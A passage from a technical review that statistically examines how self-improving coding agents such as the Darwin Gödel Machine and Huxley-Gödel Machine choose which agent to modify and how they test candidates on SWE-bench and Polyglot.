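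The best agent's 50.0% is a score out of 200 tasks, but it is unclear how many tasks the greedy agent was tested on, because 39.7% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of either 60 or 200. Solving 23 or 24 tasks out of 60 would give 38.3% or 40.0%, and solving 79 or 80 out of 200 would give 39.5% or 40.0%. The table of ablations does not include task counts. The agent may have solved 79 out of 199 tasks, with one missing because of a technical failure, or 39.7% may be an average over several tests.

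The other ablations make a total near 200 tasks more likely. The latest-only score of 23.0% equals 46 out of 200, but no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives that percentage. An agent that weak would normally have stopped after 60 tasks, so the researchers probably gave the final agent from each version a full test. If so, the smaller error of about five points applies. Comparing the two agents task by task might reduce the error further, since they probably attempted nearly all the same tasks.

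The standard error covers only luck in testing the two final agents, not luck in the search. Search luck may affect a greedy run especially strongly because every child depends on the same parent. One early agent with a high score but tangled code could hold back the rest of the run, while another greedy run might avoid such an agent and finish much higher.

On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If greedy runs vary equally little, the single greedy score of 30.0% is about four standard errors below that average. This is stronger evidence for the DGM than a comparison of single runs would be, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and nobody knows whether greedy runs vary more.

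The full DGM cost more than twice as much as either the latest-only or the fixed-modifier run, partly because it had more working agents to test. The paper gives no cost for the greedy run, so a reader with a fixed budget can't tell what greedy selection could achieve for the same money. Zhou and colleagues argue in their survey that studies should compare agents under matched conditions on tasks not used in the search, because otherwise the effects of extra attempts or familiar tasks can be mistaken for improvement.

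### Hyperagents without an archive

*Hyperagents* repeats the latest-only experiment with DGM-H, an extension of the DGM in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. Each version ran five times, for 100 iterations each. The agents worked on two tasks at once. They predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and they wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns to move.

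| Task | Starting agent | DGM-H | DGM-H without an archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting paper decisions | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Writing reward functions | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |

The table shows median scores on new tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals do not overlap on either task, and the repeated runs make this much firmer evidence than the original ablation. The paper reports that both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, the exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 6.25%, so the paper must have used a one-sided test, an approximation, or more than five pairs. If there were five pairs, DGM-H must have won all of them to reach the threshold.

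The ablation has the same weakness as the original, because each new agent becomes the next parent whatever it scores. Small breakages also lower scores sharply in this experiment. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it did not give its answers in the required format, and a single edit can fix that format or break it again. An agent that failed an early check on one task also received zero for the remaining training tasks on both. A search that cannot go back to an earlier agent will do badly under these rules, even if the landscape is not deceptive. The results are good evidence for keeping old versions, but a greedy search can also keep them.

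### Searches without an archive

A closer comparison came in late 2026, when *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELITE, a search method that makes seven children from the same parent and combines their most compatible changes into one new agent. ELITE keeps one lineage and has no archive, yet its final score was within about a point of the DGM's over three runs each. Combining changes could account for that result, so two simpler variants in the same study are better evidence about parent selection.

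Both variants used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept a single lineage. In the first, seven children of the current agent attempted the same 30 tasks, and the highest scorer became the next agent. This is close to greedy selection, though there is no mention of comparing the winner with its parent. In the second, each agent produced one child, which became the next agent without attempting any benchmark tasks, much as in the latest-only version of the DGM.

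| Method | Runs | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 3 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Best of seven children | 1 | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Only child | 1 | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The searches used SWE-bench Pro, and the other two benchmarks tested whether the gains carried over. On the 60 Pro tasks, the best-of-seven variant solved 55 and the DGM an average of 52, a difference that chance could easily produce. The variant ran only once, and it probably used more task attempts than the DGM. One round with seven working children takes 210 attempts, so four rounds would exceed the DGM's total of roughly 810. The result still shows that a search can match the DGM's score without an archive, at least when it has enough task attempts to choose among several children each round.

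More surprisingly, the only-child variant gained 21.7 points on Pro, compared with 26.7 for the DGM, whereas the DGM's own latest-only run had barely improved. The two experiments differ in model, benchmark and method, any of which could explain this. One likely reason is that Ren and colleagues check that each new agent runs and still has the functions it needs. When they removed these checks from the full ELITE method, its average score fell to 59.4%, slightly below where it started. If simple checks catch most serious damage, there is less need to go back to older agents.

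The same study also suggests that the landscape near the starting agent was not very deceptive. Ren and colleagues tested seven children that a single ELITE round had produced from the starting agent, which scored 60.0%. Six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. A greedy search would get started easily here because nearly every child improved on the starting agent, and choosing the best child would avoid the one that got worse. The landscape could become more deceptive later, after a search has used up the easy improvements.

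Like the best DGM agent's lineage, one ELITE run had dips: the retained agent's score fell twice but rose overall from 60.0% to 86.7%. ELITE does not use task scores during the search, so it kept building on the weaker agents. A search can evidently get through dips without an archive, but it has no protection if the score never recovers. Ren and colleagues list the single lineage as a limitation of their method and suggest adding an archive of earlier agents.

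### Independent sampling

Another alternative is independent sampling, which ignores earlier designs. It uses a model to generate many separate solutions, tests them all and keeps the best. If an archive-based search cannot beat this, its choice of parents adds little.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran such a comparison for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tested 50 independently sampled scaffolds. ShinkaEvolve, which builds new programs from earlier ones, tested about 60, and ADAS, the forerunner of the DGM that uses a fixed designer, could run up to 90 tests. When each scaffold answered every question three times, sampling seemed to do best. After ten repetitions, sampling and ShinkaEvolve were about equally likely to win a given comparison. A simple scaffold that asked the model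 the same question several times and took the most common answer beat every scaffold that the standard searches picked.

Gideoni and colleagues found much the same in a set of ten programming contests, where each method wrote 50 programs per problem. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. They suggest that a strictly sequential search may commit too early to a poor path. They also consider the simpler explanation that ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a file instead of writing a new program, which may use a small number of attempts less efficiently.

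*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* examines how a designer should use an archive. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, gave an ADAS-style designer three different sets of examples to read before it wrote each new agent. They averaged the results over three runs on four sets of questions, covering reading, mathematics, science and general knowledge:

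| What the designer saw | Average test score of the chosen agent |
|---|---|
| Every earlier design | 52.2% |
| Only the seven starting designs | 55.9% |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2% |

Showing the designer the whole archive led to a lower average score than showing it none of its earlier work. Showing it only the best designs did about as well as showing it none. The designs it wrote without seeing its earlier work were also more varied, and together they answered the widest range of questions. So an archive can lower performance if the designer has to read all of it. The DGM avoids this problem because the archive supplies parents, and each parent edits only its own code.

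These experiments also differ from the DGM in how much a new design depends on earlier ones. A model can write a whole scaffold for mathematics questions in a single attempt. The best SWE-bench agent accumulated six changes, some of which built directly on others. The equivalent of independent sampling would be to make all 80 children from the base agent and keep the best one. Those children could not accumulate changes, because the DGM's diagnosis prompt asks for only one improvement at a time. Sampling might do better if the prompt asked for several.

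A limited search for studies from 2026 found none that compared archive-based selection, greedy selection and independent sampling on the same budget for self-modifying coding agents. Wang and colleagues come closest by comparing SICA, the DGM and their Huxley-Gödel Machine at equal numbers of evaluations.

Polyglot would suit a fuller test because its tasks are cheap. If greedy runs vary as little as the DGM's did, three of them would reduce the standard error of the difference between the two averages to about two points, enough to confirm or rule out an eight-point advantage. The same tests could include 80 independent children of the base agent, with a final score on Polyglot tasks that the search had not used.

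## Which agent should be modified next?

The methods described so far, with or without an archive, choose which agent to modify next mainly by score. Greedy selection takes the top scorer. In the DGM, the choice also depends on how many working children an agent has, but Zhang and colleagues treat a higher coding score as evidence of "the capacity for further self-improvement". In October 2025, Wang and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, disputed this. They argued that a high-scoring agent may have children that never improve on it, while a lower-scoring agent's descendants may keep improving. They call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch", where metaproductivity is an agent's capacity to produce better descendants.

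The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by the test results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The word comes from biology, where mammals form one clade and primates form a smaller clade within it. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades in the 1950s.

### Two measures of potential

Suppose a search modifies agent a next, carries on by its usual rules until the budget runs out, and then picks a final agent. Wang and colleagues define two quantities:

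GMP(a) = expected score of the final agent, if the search picks it from the whole tree

CMP(a) = expected score of the final agent, if the search picks it from a's clade

GMP stands for global metaproductivity and CMP for clade-metaproductivity. If the search can always identify the best agent, CMP becomes:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in a's final clade ]

Here U(a′) is the share of all tasks that agent a′ solves, and E is the average over the ways the rest of the search might go.

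A search should ideally maximize GMP, because the final agent can come from anywhere in the tree. But GMP is hard to estimate because it depends on the whole tree, so Wang and colleagues instead use CMP, which depends on only one family.

The two can disagree. Suppose there is time for one more edit, and the tree contains agent X, which scores 50%, and agent Y, which scores 30%. Modifying X is certain to produce a child that scores 51%. Modifying Y has a 30% chance of producing one that scores 70%, and otherwise achieves nothing. Then:

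| Agent to modify | CMP | GMP |
|---|---|---|
| X | 51% | 51% |
| Y | 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42% | 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56% |

CMP favours X, but Y is the better choice because the search can still submit X if modifying Y produces nothing better. CMP does not account for how an archive limits the loss from risky edits.

Neither quantity depends only on an agent's code. The same agent has a higher CMP when 50 edits remain than when only one does, and a lower CMP if the search is unlikely to modify its descendants.

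### Estimating CMP from a clade's results

CMP concerns the future, so HGM has to estimate it from the results it already has. It adds up every task attempt by every agent in the clade:

estimated CMP(a) = successes in a's clade / attempts in a's clade

Here is an invented example with two agents from separate branches:

| Agent | Own results | Descendants' results | Whole clade | Estimated CMP |
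|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 50 of 140 | 36% |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 45 of 80 (56%) | 53 of 100 | 53% |

Greedy selection would modify A. The DGM would pick A almost twice as often as B if they had equally many working children. HGM would strongly favour B, because A's descendants have done badly and B's have done well. This difference doesn't affect the DGM's choice, because its formula lowers an agent's weight by the same amount for a good child as for a bad one.

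Pooling results also gives HGM more data. B's own score rests on only 20 attempts, but its clade has 100.

The estimate is an average, though, while CMP depends on the best agent a clade will contain. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones can have a low average and a high CMP. HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that are doing well. Suppose a clade contains one agent that solves 60% of tasks and another that solves 20%. With 20 tests each, the clade's success rate is 40%. If the better agent gets 50 tests and the other gets 10, the rate rises to 53%.

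Wang and colleagues argue that an ancestor with a modest score can be very valuable if its descendants keep improving. Their rule is limited in how often it would return to such an ancestor, because a clade's success rate is a weighted average of the founder's own score and the rates of its children's clades. B's descendants have a combined rate of 56%, so at least one of B's children must have a clade rate of 56% or more, and that child ranks above B. More generally, the agent with the highest clade rate in the tree always has a score of its own at least as high as that rate. The rule therefore favours successful families, but within a family it tends to pick the later, better agents over the ancestor that produced them. It differs most from a score-based rule when a high-scoring agent has children that perform poorly, as A does.

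Running many tests in parallel adds a bias. Agents usually finish easy tasks sooner, so a new agent's first results make it look better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared once an agent had more than 50 results.

### Thompson sampling

HGM does not simply modify the agent with the highest estimate. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options whose success rates are uncertain. For each agent, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, a curve that shows which success rates are plausible given the results so far. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is:

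Beta( τ × (1 + clade successes), τ × (1 + clade failures) )

At the start of a run, τ is 1. In the example, A's draws come from Beta(51, 91), which centres on 36% and typically varies by about 4 percentage points. B's come from Beta(54, 48), which centres on 53% and varies by about 5. A's draw would be higher than B's less than once in 200 draws.

With less evidence, the choice is much less certain. If A's clade had passed 5 of 14 tasks and B's 5 of 10, A would win about a quarter of the time. An agent that has done badly on a few tests therefore still has a chance of being chosen, which shrinks as the failures accumulate.

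The factor τ makes the choice less random as the run goes on. It equals the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it is 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth is left. Multiplying both numbers in the Beta distribution by τ keeps its centre in the same place but makes it narrower. Suppose one clade has passed 50 of 100 tasks and another 45 of 100, and these results never change:

| Budget left | τ | Chance that the lower-rated clade wins |
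|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 24% |
| Half | 2 | 16% |
| A tenth | 10 | 1% |

With a tenth of the budget left, HGM treats its results as if there were ten times as many. This makes sense because a risky line begun near the end has little time to produce a better agent. But no new evidence supports the extra confidence, so late in a run HGM may concentrate on one family because of a small lead that arose by chance.

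At the end, HGM goes back to individual results and submits the agent with the highest cautious estimate, which is a low percentile of the agent's Beta distribution. Wang and colleagues give the setting as 1, presumably the first percentile. An agent that passed 36 of 60 tasks would have a cautious estimate of about 45%, compared with about 34% for one that passed 6 of 8, so HGM would submit the first agent despite its lower raw score.

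### Theorem 1: a perfect oracle

Wang and colleagues justify CMP by connecting it to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Their Theorem 1 states that, under certain assumptions, "access to the CMP oracle is sufficient to implement the Gödel Machine". The oracle is an imaginary device that returns the exact CMP of any agent.

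The proof describes a simplified Gödel machine that holds only two agents, a parent and its newest child. At each step it either accepts the child as the next parent or rejects it and keeps the old one. The chosen agent then produces a new child, which uses up one unit of the budget. When the budget runs out, the machine submits either the current parent or the current child. The argument has three steps:

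1. The machine can never return to an agent outside the clade of the one it keeps. The final agent must therefore come from that clade.
2. The expected final score after keeping an agent is therefore exactly that agent's CMP.
3. Keeping whichever agent has the higher CMP, with ties going to the parent, is the best decision at every step. A Gödel machine that could prove which option was better would make the same decision.

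In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the expected final result of taking an action and then continuing. The proof amounts to showing that CMP and the Q-value are the same in this setting.

Several assumptions make this possible. Finding proofs takes no time, whereas Schmidhuber's original design takes the search time into account. The machine also knows its utility function fully and reasons from a complete set of axioms.

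Trials must be repeatable, so that earlier events do not affect how likely an agent is to solve a task. Trials on coding benchmarks meet this condition, but trials on a live system would not, because one bad command could change every later task.

Finally, only the last agent's score counts. This suits a search meant only to produce one good agent, but it leaves out any damage that earlier agents do and the cost of running them. It also treats every self-modification as equally expensive.

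Wang and colleagues call the proof "a simple observation", which is fair because an exact CMP already accounts for every edit that might follow. Once the oracle supplies that value, the machine has little left to work out before it chooses.

The theorem supports much weaker conclusions about HGM itself. HGM estimates CMP by averaging past results, and the proof doesn't limit how far this estimate can be from the true CMP or how much harm an error would do. HGM also keeps an archive, so it can return to agents that the simplified machine would have lost for good. The first step of the proof then fails, and even selecting by the true CMP can lead to the wrong agent, as it did with X and Y. The paper's subtitle describes HGM as developing agents "by an Approximation of the Optimal Self-Improving Machine", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the approximation is good, so experiments have to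 test whether the estimate is useful.

### Do clade results predict later success?

Wang and colleagues tested their estimate on finished search trees. For each agent, they found the highest average score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then measured the linear correlation between this score and each method's selection criterion. For SICA (the greedy method) and the DGM, the criterion was the agent's own score.

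| Criterion | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM: clade's success rate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| DGM: own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| SICA: own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more test results.

HGM's estimate has an advantage because it is calculated from the same descendants whose success it is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant before calculating the estimate. If an agent had two children, C and D, and its best descendant came from C's branch, they used only D's branch to predict how well C's branch would do.

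This precaution is sensible, but it means the test can't include agents with only one child. The exclusions leave such an agent with no results, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The SICA and DGM figures don't have this restriction.

The methods were probably also measured on different trees. The paper refers to "the expanded search tree after each method has completed its run", which implies that each criterion was tested on the tree its own search produced. The correlations would then reflect differences between the sets of agents as well as between the criteria. A cleaner test would apply all the criteria to the same tree.

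The trees also differed greatly in size. SICA tests every new agent on all 60 tasks, and its SWE-bench run broke down after 360 task attempts, or about six agents. A correlation of 0.44 is nearly meaningless with so few. HGM's rule for adding agents would have produced about 55 agents by the end of its run, though many of them would have had fewer than two children. The paper gives no margins of error. If HGM's unweighted SWE-bench figure is based on 20 agents, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.78, which includes both rivals' figures.

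The clade estimate leads in all four columns. On Polyglot, its lead is large whether or not the predictions are weighted. On SWE-bench, the lead is wide with weighting but narrow without it, and the paper's opening chart shows only the weighted figures.

Even a real advantage would have two possible explanations. A clade's record may reflect something about long-term potential that a score misses, such as whether the code is easy to extend. Or, because relatives tend to perform alike, pooling their results may just give a less noisy measure of how good the agents in that family already are. In that case, an agent's own score might predict just as well if it were based on as many tests as its clade's rate. Wang and colleagues note the statistical benefit but report no experiment that separates the two explanations.

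### What other searches show about high scorers

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalyzes the DGM's public logs, and its results support the second explanation. A parent that scores 10 points higher tends to have children that score 6.5 points higher (a slope of 0.65). This is unsurprising, since a child inherits most of its parent's code.

A parent's score helps predict how good its child will be, but Rong He found no sign that better parents produce larger improvements. To avoid confusing skill with luck, the analysis measured the parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the child's gain on the other. The slope of gain against parent quality was −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to +0.02.

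In the DGM's SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six, and the average gain was 1.1 points. Rong He simulated the run with edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as widely as those of the real edits. Using the DGM's own rules for choosing parents, the simulated searches reached a median best score of 51%, against 50% in the real run. All the simulated agents were equally good at improving themselves, so the rise came from keeping lucky edits and building on them. Because the simulation took its settings from the same run, it shows only that this process is sufficient to explain the DGM's rise. The rise is therefore not in itself evidence that agents differ in metaproductivity.

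In the logs, when agents edited themselves, the share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the base agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%. A scaffold that can keep modifying itself without breaking will produce more working descendants to choose from, and a coding score measures this ability only indirectly.

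Another group ran a more direct test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, put together four pools of four evolved agents, two pools for customer-service tasks in banking and two for coding in a terminal. Every agent produced three children through the same procedure. In none of the four pools did the highest-scoring agent produce the largest average improvement. They also calculated how often the selection rules of three existing methods would have picked the parent with the largest improvement:

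| Tasks | Editable parts | Existing rules | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Source code | 17.5% | 25% |
| Banking | Outer layer only | 8.8% | 25% |
| Coding | Source code | 59.5% | 25% |
| Coding | Outer layer only | 55.7% | 25% |

The existing rules did worse than chance on banking tasks but much better on coding tasks, which are closer to what the DGM does. With only four agents in each pool and three children per agent, either result could be largely due to luck.

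The test also measured improvement over the parent, which puts high scorers at a disadvantage because they have less left to gain. But the aim of a search is to produce agents with high scores. Raising an agent from 60% to 62% is more useful than raising one from 30% to 38%, at least if the search is about to end. *Beneath the Surface* proposes an improved search method that still chooses the highest scorer as the parent and uses other information only to break ties.

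*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search over training algorithms for language models that looked more than one generation ahead. The search kept three parents in each of 21 rounds. The top-scoring parent had the strongest eventual descendant in 10 rounds, or 48%, while a random choice among the three would succeed 33% of the time. But in 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower scorer's best descendant beat the higher scorer's, about as often as a coin toss would predict. All the parents had already survived selection, so these results are weak evidence of how well scores separate good agents from bad ones across a whole archive.

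Rating parents by their descendants' results can also make a search worse. *Organon* (2026) describes a search in which an agent can revise the rule for choosing parents. On one program-optimization task, the rule rated each program by its own result or its best child's result, whichever was higher. This kept a parent with a 1.13× result ahead of a candidate with 2.85×, and the search produced the two worst results of its batch. The rule gave a parent its best child's rating, even though any new edit would start from the parent's own weaker code. The agent responded by cutting the weight of descendants' results to 5%. HGM's average is less prone to this error because a weak parent's own results lower its rating below that of its best child's branch.

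### HGM, the DGM and SICA with equal numbers of tests

Wang and colleagues also ran all three methods from the same starting agent, adapted from the DGM's code, and allowed each method 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, one version of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder made the edits and another attempted the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
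|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% (24 of 60) | 20.3% (12 of 59) |
| SICA | 50.0% (30 of 60) | 25.4% (15 of 59) |
| DGM | 53.3% (32 of 60) | 27.1% (16 of 59) |
| HGM | 56.7% (34 of 60) | 30.5% (18 of 59) |

The paper gives only percentages for Polyglot, but all four fit a sample of 59 tasks.

HGM scored highest on both benchmarks and used fewer CPU-hours. It beat the DGM by two tasks on each benchmark, or just over three percentage points. With samples this small, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two agents by eight or nine points. The paper reports one score per method on each benchmark and no spread across repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold if the searches were repeated.

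SICA's SWE-bench score is hard to interpret because its prompts grew too long for the model, and it began to fail repeatedly after 360 of its 800 attempts. The prompts may have grown because SICA lets each agent consult the full history of the search. By then, SICA had already found an agent that solved 30 tasks, two fewer than the DGM's. On Polyglot, where SICA didn't have this problem, it finished one task behind the DGM. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that an archive beats greedy selection, although SICA and the DGM differ in more than how they choose a parent.

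HGM also differs from the DGM in several ways. It chooses parents by clade, tests agents one task at a time, decides separately when to create a new agent, and picks its final agent more cautiously. Any of these could account for two extra tasks. The most informative control would keep the rest of HGM but choose parents by their own scores. Wang and colleagues do not report this control, so their results do not show how much of HGM's advantage, if it is real, comes from estimating CMP.

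### A longer run and new benchmarks

In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and allowed 8,000 attempts. They removed the editing tool from the starting agent, leaving only the shell, and raised the time limit from one hour to five. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, or from 266 tasks to 307. They report that this score beat every human-designed GPT-5 mini agent on the official leaderboard at the time.

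Chance in testing would not easily explain the gain of 41 tasks, but the search used the same 500 tasks to choose its winner, which inflates the final score. HGM's agent solved only eight more tasks than the human-written mini-SWE-agent, which also has only a shell and solved 299 (59.8%) with the same model in Xia and colleagues' tests.

SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench, provides a test on new problems. It shares 93 tasks with SWE-bench Verified, so the other 207 played no part in the search. Wang and colleagues compared HGM's agent with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system:

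| Agent and model | 207 new tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HGM's starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 72 solved (34.8%) | 44.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 82 solved (39.6%) | 47.6% |
| HGM's best agent, GPT-5 mini | 83 solved (40.1%) | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 100 solved (48.3%) | 56.7% |
| HGM's best agent, GPT-5 | 101 solved (48.8%) | 57.3% |

On the new tasks, evolution raised the number solved from 72 to 83. The gain is modest and close to what chance could produce, but it suggests that the search did more than fit the agent to its own test set. When both used GPT-5 mini, HGM's best agent solved one more task than SWE-agent.

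The last two rows are the basis for the paper's claim of "human-level" agent design. The two agents ran on different models, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the scaffold. Their scores are also too close to rank them reliably. In Wang and colleagues' October 2025 preprint, the GPT-5 agent scored 47.8% on the new tasks, one task behind SWE-agent. In the final version it scored 48.8%, one task ahead. In both versions, it performed about as well as a good human-designed agent.

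The final version of the paper also reports a score of 27.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of newer tasks that models are less likely to have memorized. The previous best score on its leaderboard was 24.7%. HGM's agent used GPT-5.1 Codex mini for this test, but the paper gives no score for the starting agent with that model, so readers can't tell how much the evolved scaffold contributed.

Liu and colleagues later reran HGM with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a baseline for their own system. With the same budget as that system, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 77.9% on a Polyglot sample. The SWE-bench scaffold also raised the scores of other models, from 50.0% to 60.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 45.0% to 70.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

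The large Polyglot gain barely carried over to other benchmarks. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot scored 13.3% on a sample of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent, and 43.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 41.7%. Liu and colleagues' system did better on all of these tests. It chooses parents in the same way as HGM but changes the evidence each agent receives before rewriting itself.

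## How can many agents be tested when each test is expensive?

Every rule for choosing a parent depends on test results, and running the tests takes up most of a search's budget. Testing all 80 of the DGM's children on all 200 of its SWE-bench tasks would have taken 16,000 attempts and, at nearly $6 each, cost about $93,000. A search can run fewer tests, or run most of them on the agents that look best, but either way it will misjudge some agents.

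### The DGM's three stages

Zhang and colleagues start each new agent on a short test and extend the test only if the agent does well. They call this staged evaluation. On SWE-bench it has three stages:

| Stage | New tasks | Total so far | Source of the new tasks | Agents that take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Django | Every child |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 25 Django, 25 Sphinx | Children that can still edit code |
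| 3 | 140 | 200 | 118 Django, 22 Astropy | Agents above 40% on the first 60 tasks and in the archive's top two |

An agent must solve more than 40% of the 60 tasks, or at least 25, to reach the third stage. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold as a rule of thumb, based on the noise they saw in preliminary runs.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" gives no pass mark for the first stage on SWE-bench, and describes it only as a check of "basic codebase-editing functionality". The pass mark matters because a working but weak agent can fail all ten tasks in the first stage by chance. Even if one solved task were enough to pass, an agent that solves 20% of tasks on average, as the base agent does, would fail about 11% of the time.

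On Polyglot, an agent must solve more than 40% of ten exercises, which means at least five, before it attempts the set of 50. This is a demanding rule, since the run's best agent scored 38.0% on those 50. If the ten exercises are typical, the rule would stop about two-thirds of agents with a true success rate of 38%. The Python version of "dominoes" is on both lists, so together they contain 59 different exercises. That probably explains why the Polyglot scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison are consistent with a sample of 59 exercises.

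The mix of projects also changes between stages. Sphinx supplies 25 of the first 60 tasks and the same 25 of the full 200. An agent that solves half of all Django and Astropy tasks but only 30% of Sphinx tasks would therefore average 41.7% on the first 60 and 47.5% on all 200. Its score would rise by almost six points because it took the longer test, and the search would then compare that score with those of agents that had attempted only 60 tasks.

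### How much of a score is luck?

If an agent solves a share p of tasks on average, the standard deviation of its score on n tasks is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

This is roughly how far luck typically moves the score. The last column below applies the same reasoning to a group of 20 equally good agents, all with a true success rate of 40%, and gives the score that the luckiest of them would get on average:

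| Tasks | Standard deviation at a true rate of 50% | Best score among 20 agents that all truly score 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 69% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 52% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 46% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 44% |

On 60 tasks, then, a search could report a rise from 40% to 52% without having improved anything.

Noise causes two kinds of mistake at the 40% threshold. About a quarter of the time, an agent with a true rate of 45% will score 40% or less on 60 tasks and miss the third stage. An agent with a true rate of 35% will score above 40% about one time in six, and may then take a top-two place from a better agent.

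The third stage only partly corrects lucky scores. Suppose an agent with a true rate of 40% solves 31 of the first 60 tasks, or 51.7%. It will solve about 56 of the next 140, for a total of about 87 out of 200, or 43.5%. This score is still too high because it includes the lucky first 60. Zhang and colleagues could have removed this error by ranking promoted agents on the 140 new tasks alone. Agents that don't reach the third stage keep their original scores.

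These calculations overstate the noise because they treat each agent's tasks as a fresh random sample. The DGM gives every agent the same tasks, and an agent will solve some of them every time and others never. Suppose an agent always solves 25% of the tasks, never solves 45%, and solves the remaining 30% half the time. Its average score is 40%, but only 18 of the 60 tasks vary between runs, so the standard deviation is 3.5 points instead of 6.3. The best of 20 such agents would score about 47%, not 52%. The 6.3-point standard deviation is still the right one for predicting how an agent will do on other tasks.

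### Testing one task at a time

The DGM and SICA give each new agent a whole batch of tests before doing anything else. Wang and colleagues object that an agent can fail nine tasks in a row and still get more tests, while an older, more promising agent gets none. At each step, their system, HGM, either creates one new agent or tests one existing agent on one task.

It creates a new agent when

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents

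where N is the number of task attempts so far. This lets the tree grow quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Task attempts | Approximate number of agents | Average attempts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 6 |
| 400 | 36 | 11 |
| 800 | 55 | 15 |
| 8,000 | 220 | 36 |

The rule comes from research on "infinite-armed bandits", problems in which a gambler with an unlimited number of slot machines must divide a fixed number of plays between learning about familiar machines and trying new ones. With 800 tests in total, a search that gave every agent 60 could compare only 13 agents. HGM compares about four times as many agents, with about a quarter as many tests each.

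HGM picks which agent to test by Thompson sampling, the same random method it uses to choose parents, but here it uses only the agent's own results, not those of its descendants. Suppose that early in a run one agent has solved 30 of 60 tasks and a new agent has no results. The new agent would win a draw between the two half the time. It would win about 7% of the time after failing its first three tasks, and about 2% after failing its first five. HGM would therefore soon run most of its tests on other agents, whereas the DGM would run all ten first-stage tasks on the new agent before making any decision.

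HGM corrects scores raised by good luck more reliably than scores lowered by bad luck. An agent that starts with a few lucky successes gets more tests, which bring its score down to a realistic level. But an agent that solves half of all tasks has a one-in-eight chance of failing its first three, and it will then get few tests to correct its score. HGM never discards such an agent, but may hardly test it again when there are dozens of others to choose from.

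Because HGM tests some agents more than others, it also picks its final agent by a cautious estimate, a low percentile of each agent's plausible success rates, instead of by raw score. The formula Wang and colleagues print does not match this description. It gives the probability that an agent's true success rate is below a chosen setting, so picking the highest value would favour the worst agents. At their setting of 1, every agent would get the same value. Using the inverse of that function, with a setting of 1%, would produce the rule they describe in words.

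HGM's cautious rule does not help when the leading agents have all had the same number of tests, because it then picks the one with the highest raw score. This can easily happen on a set of 60 tasks, since HGM never gives an agent the same task twice and so can test each agent at most 60 times. The winner's score may still be partly due to luck, as in the DGM.

### Running tests in parallel

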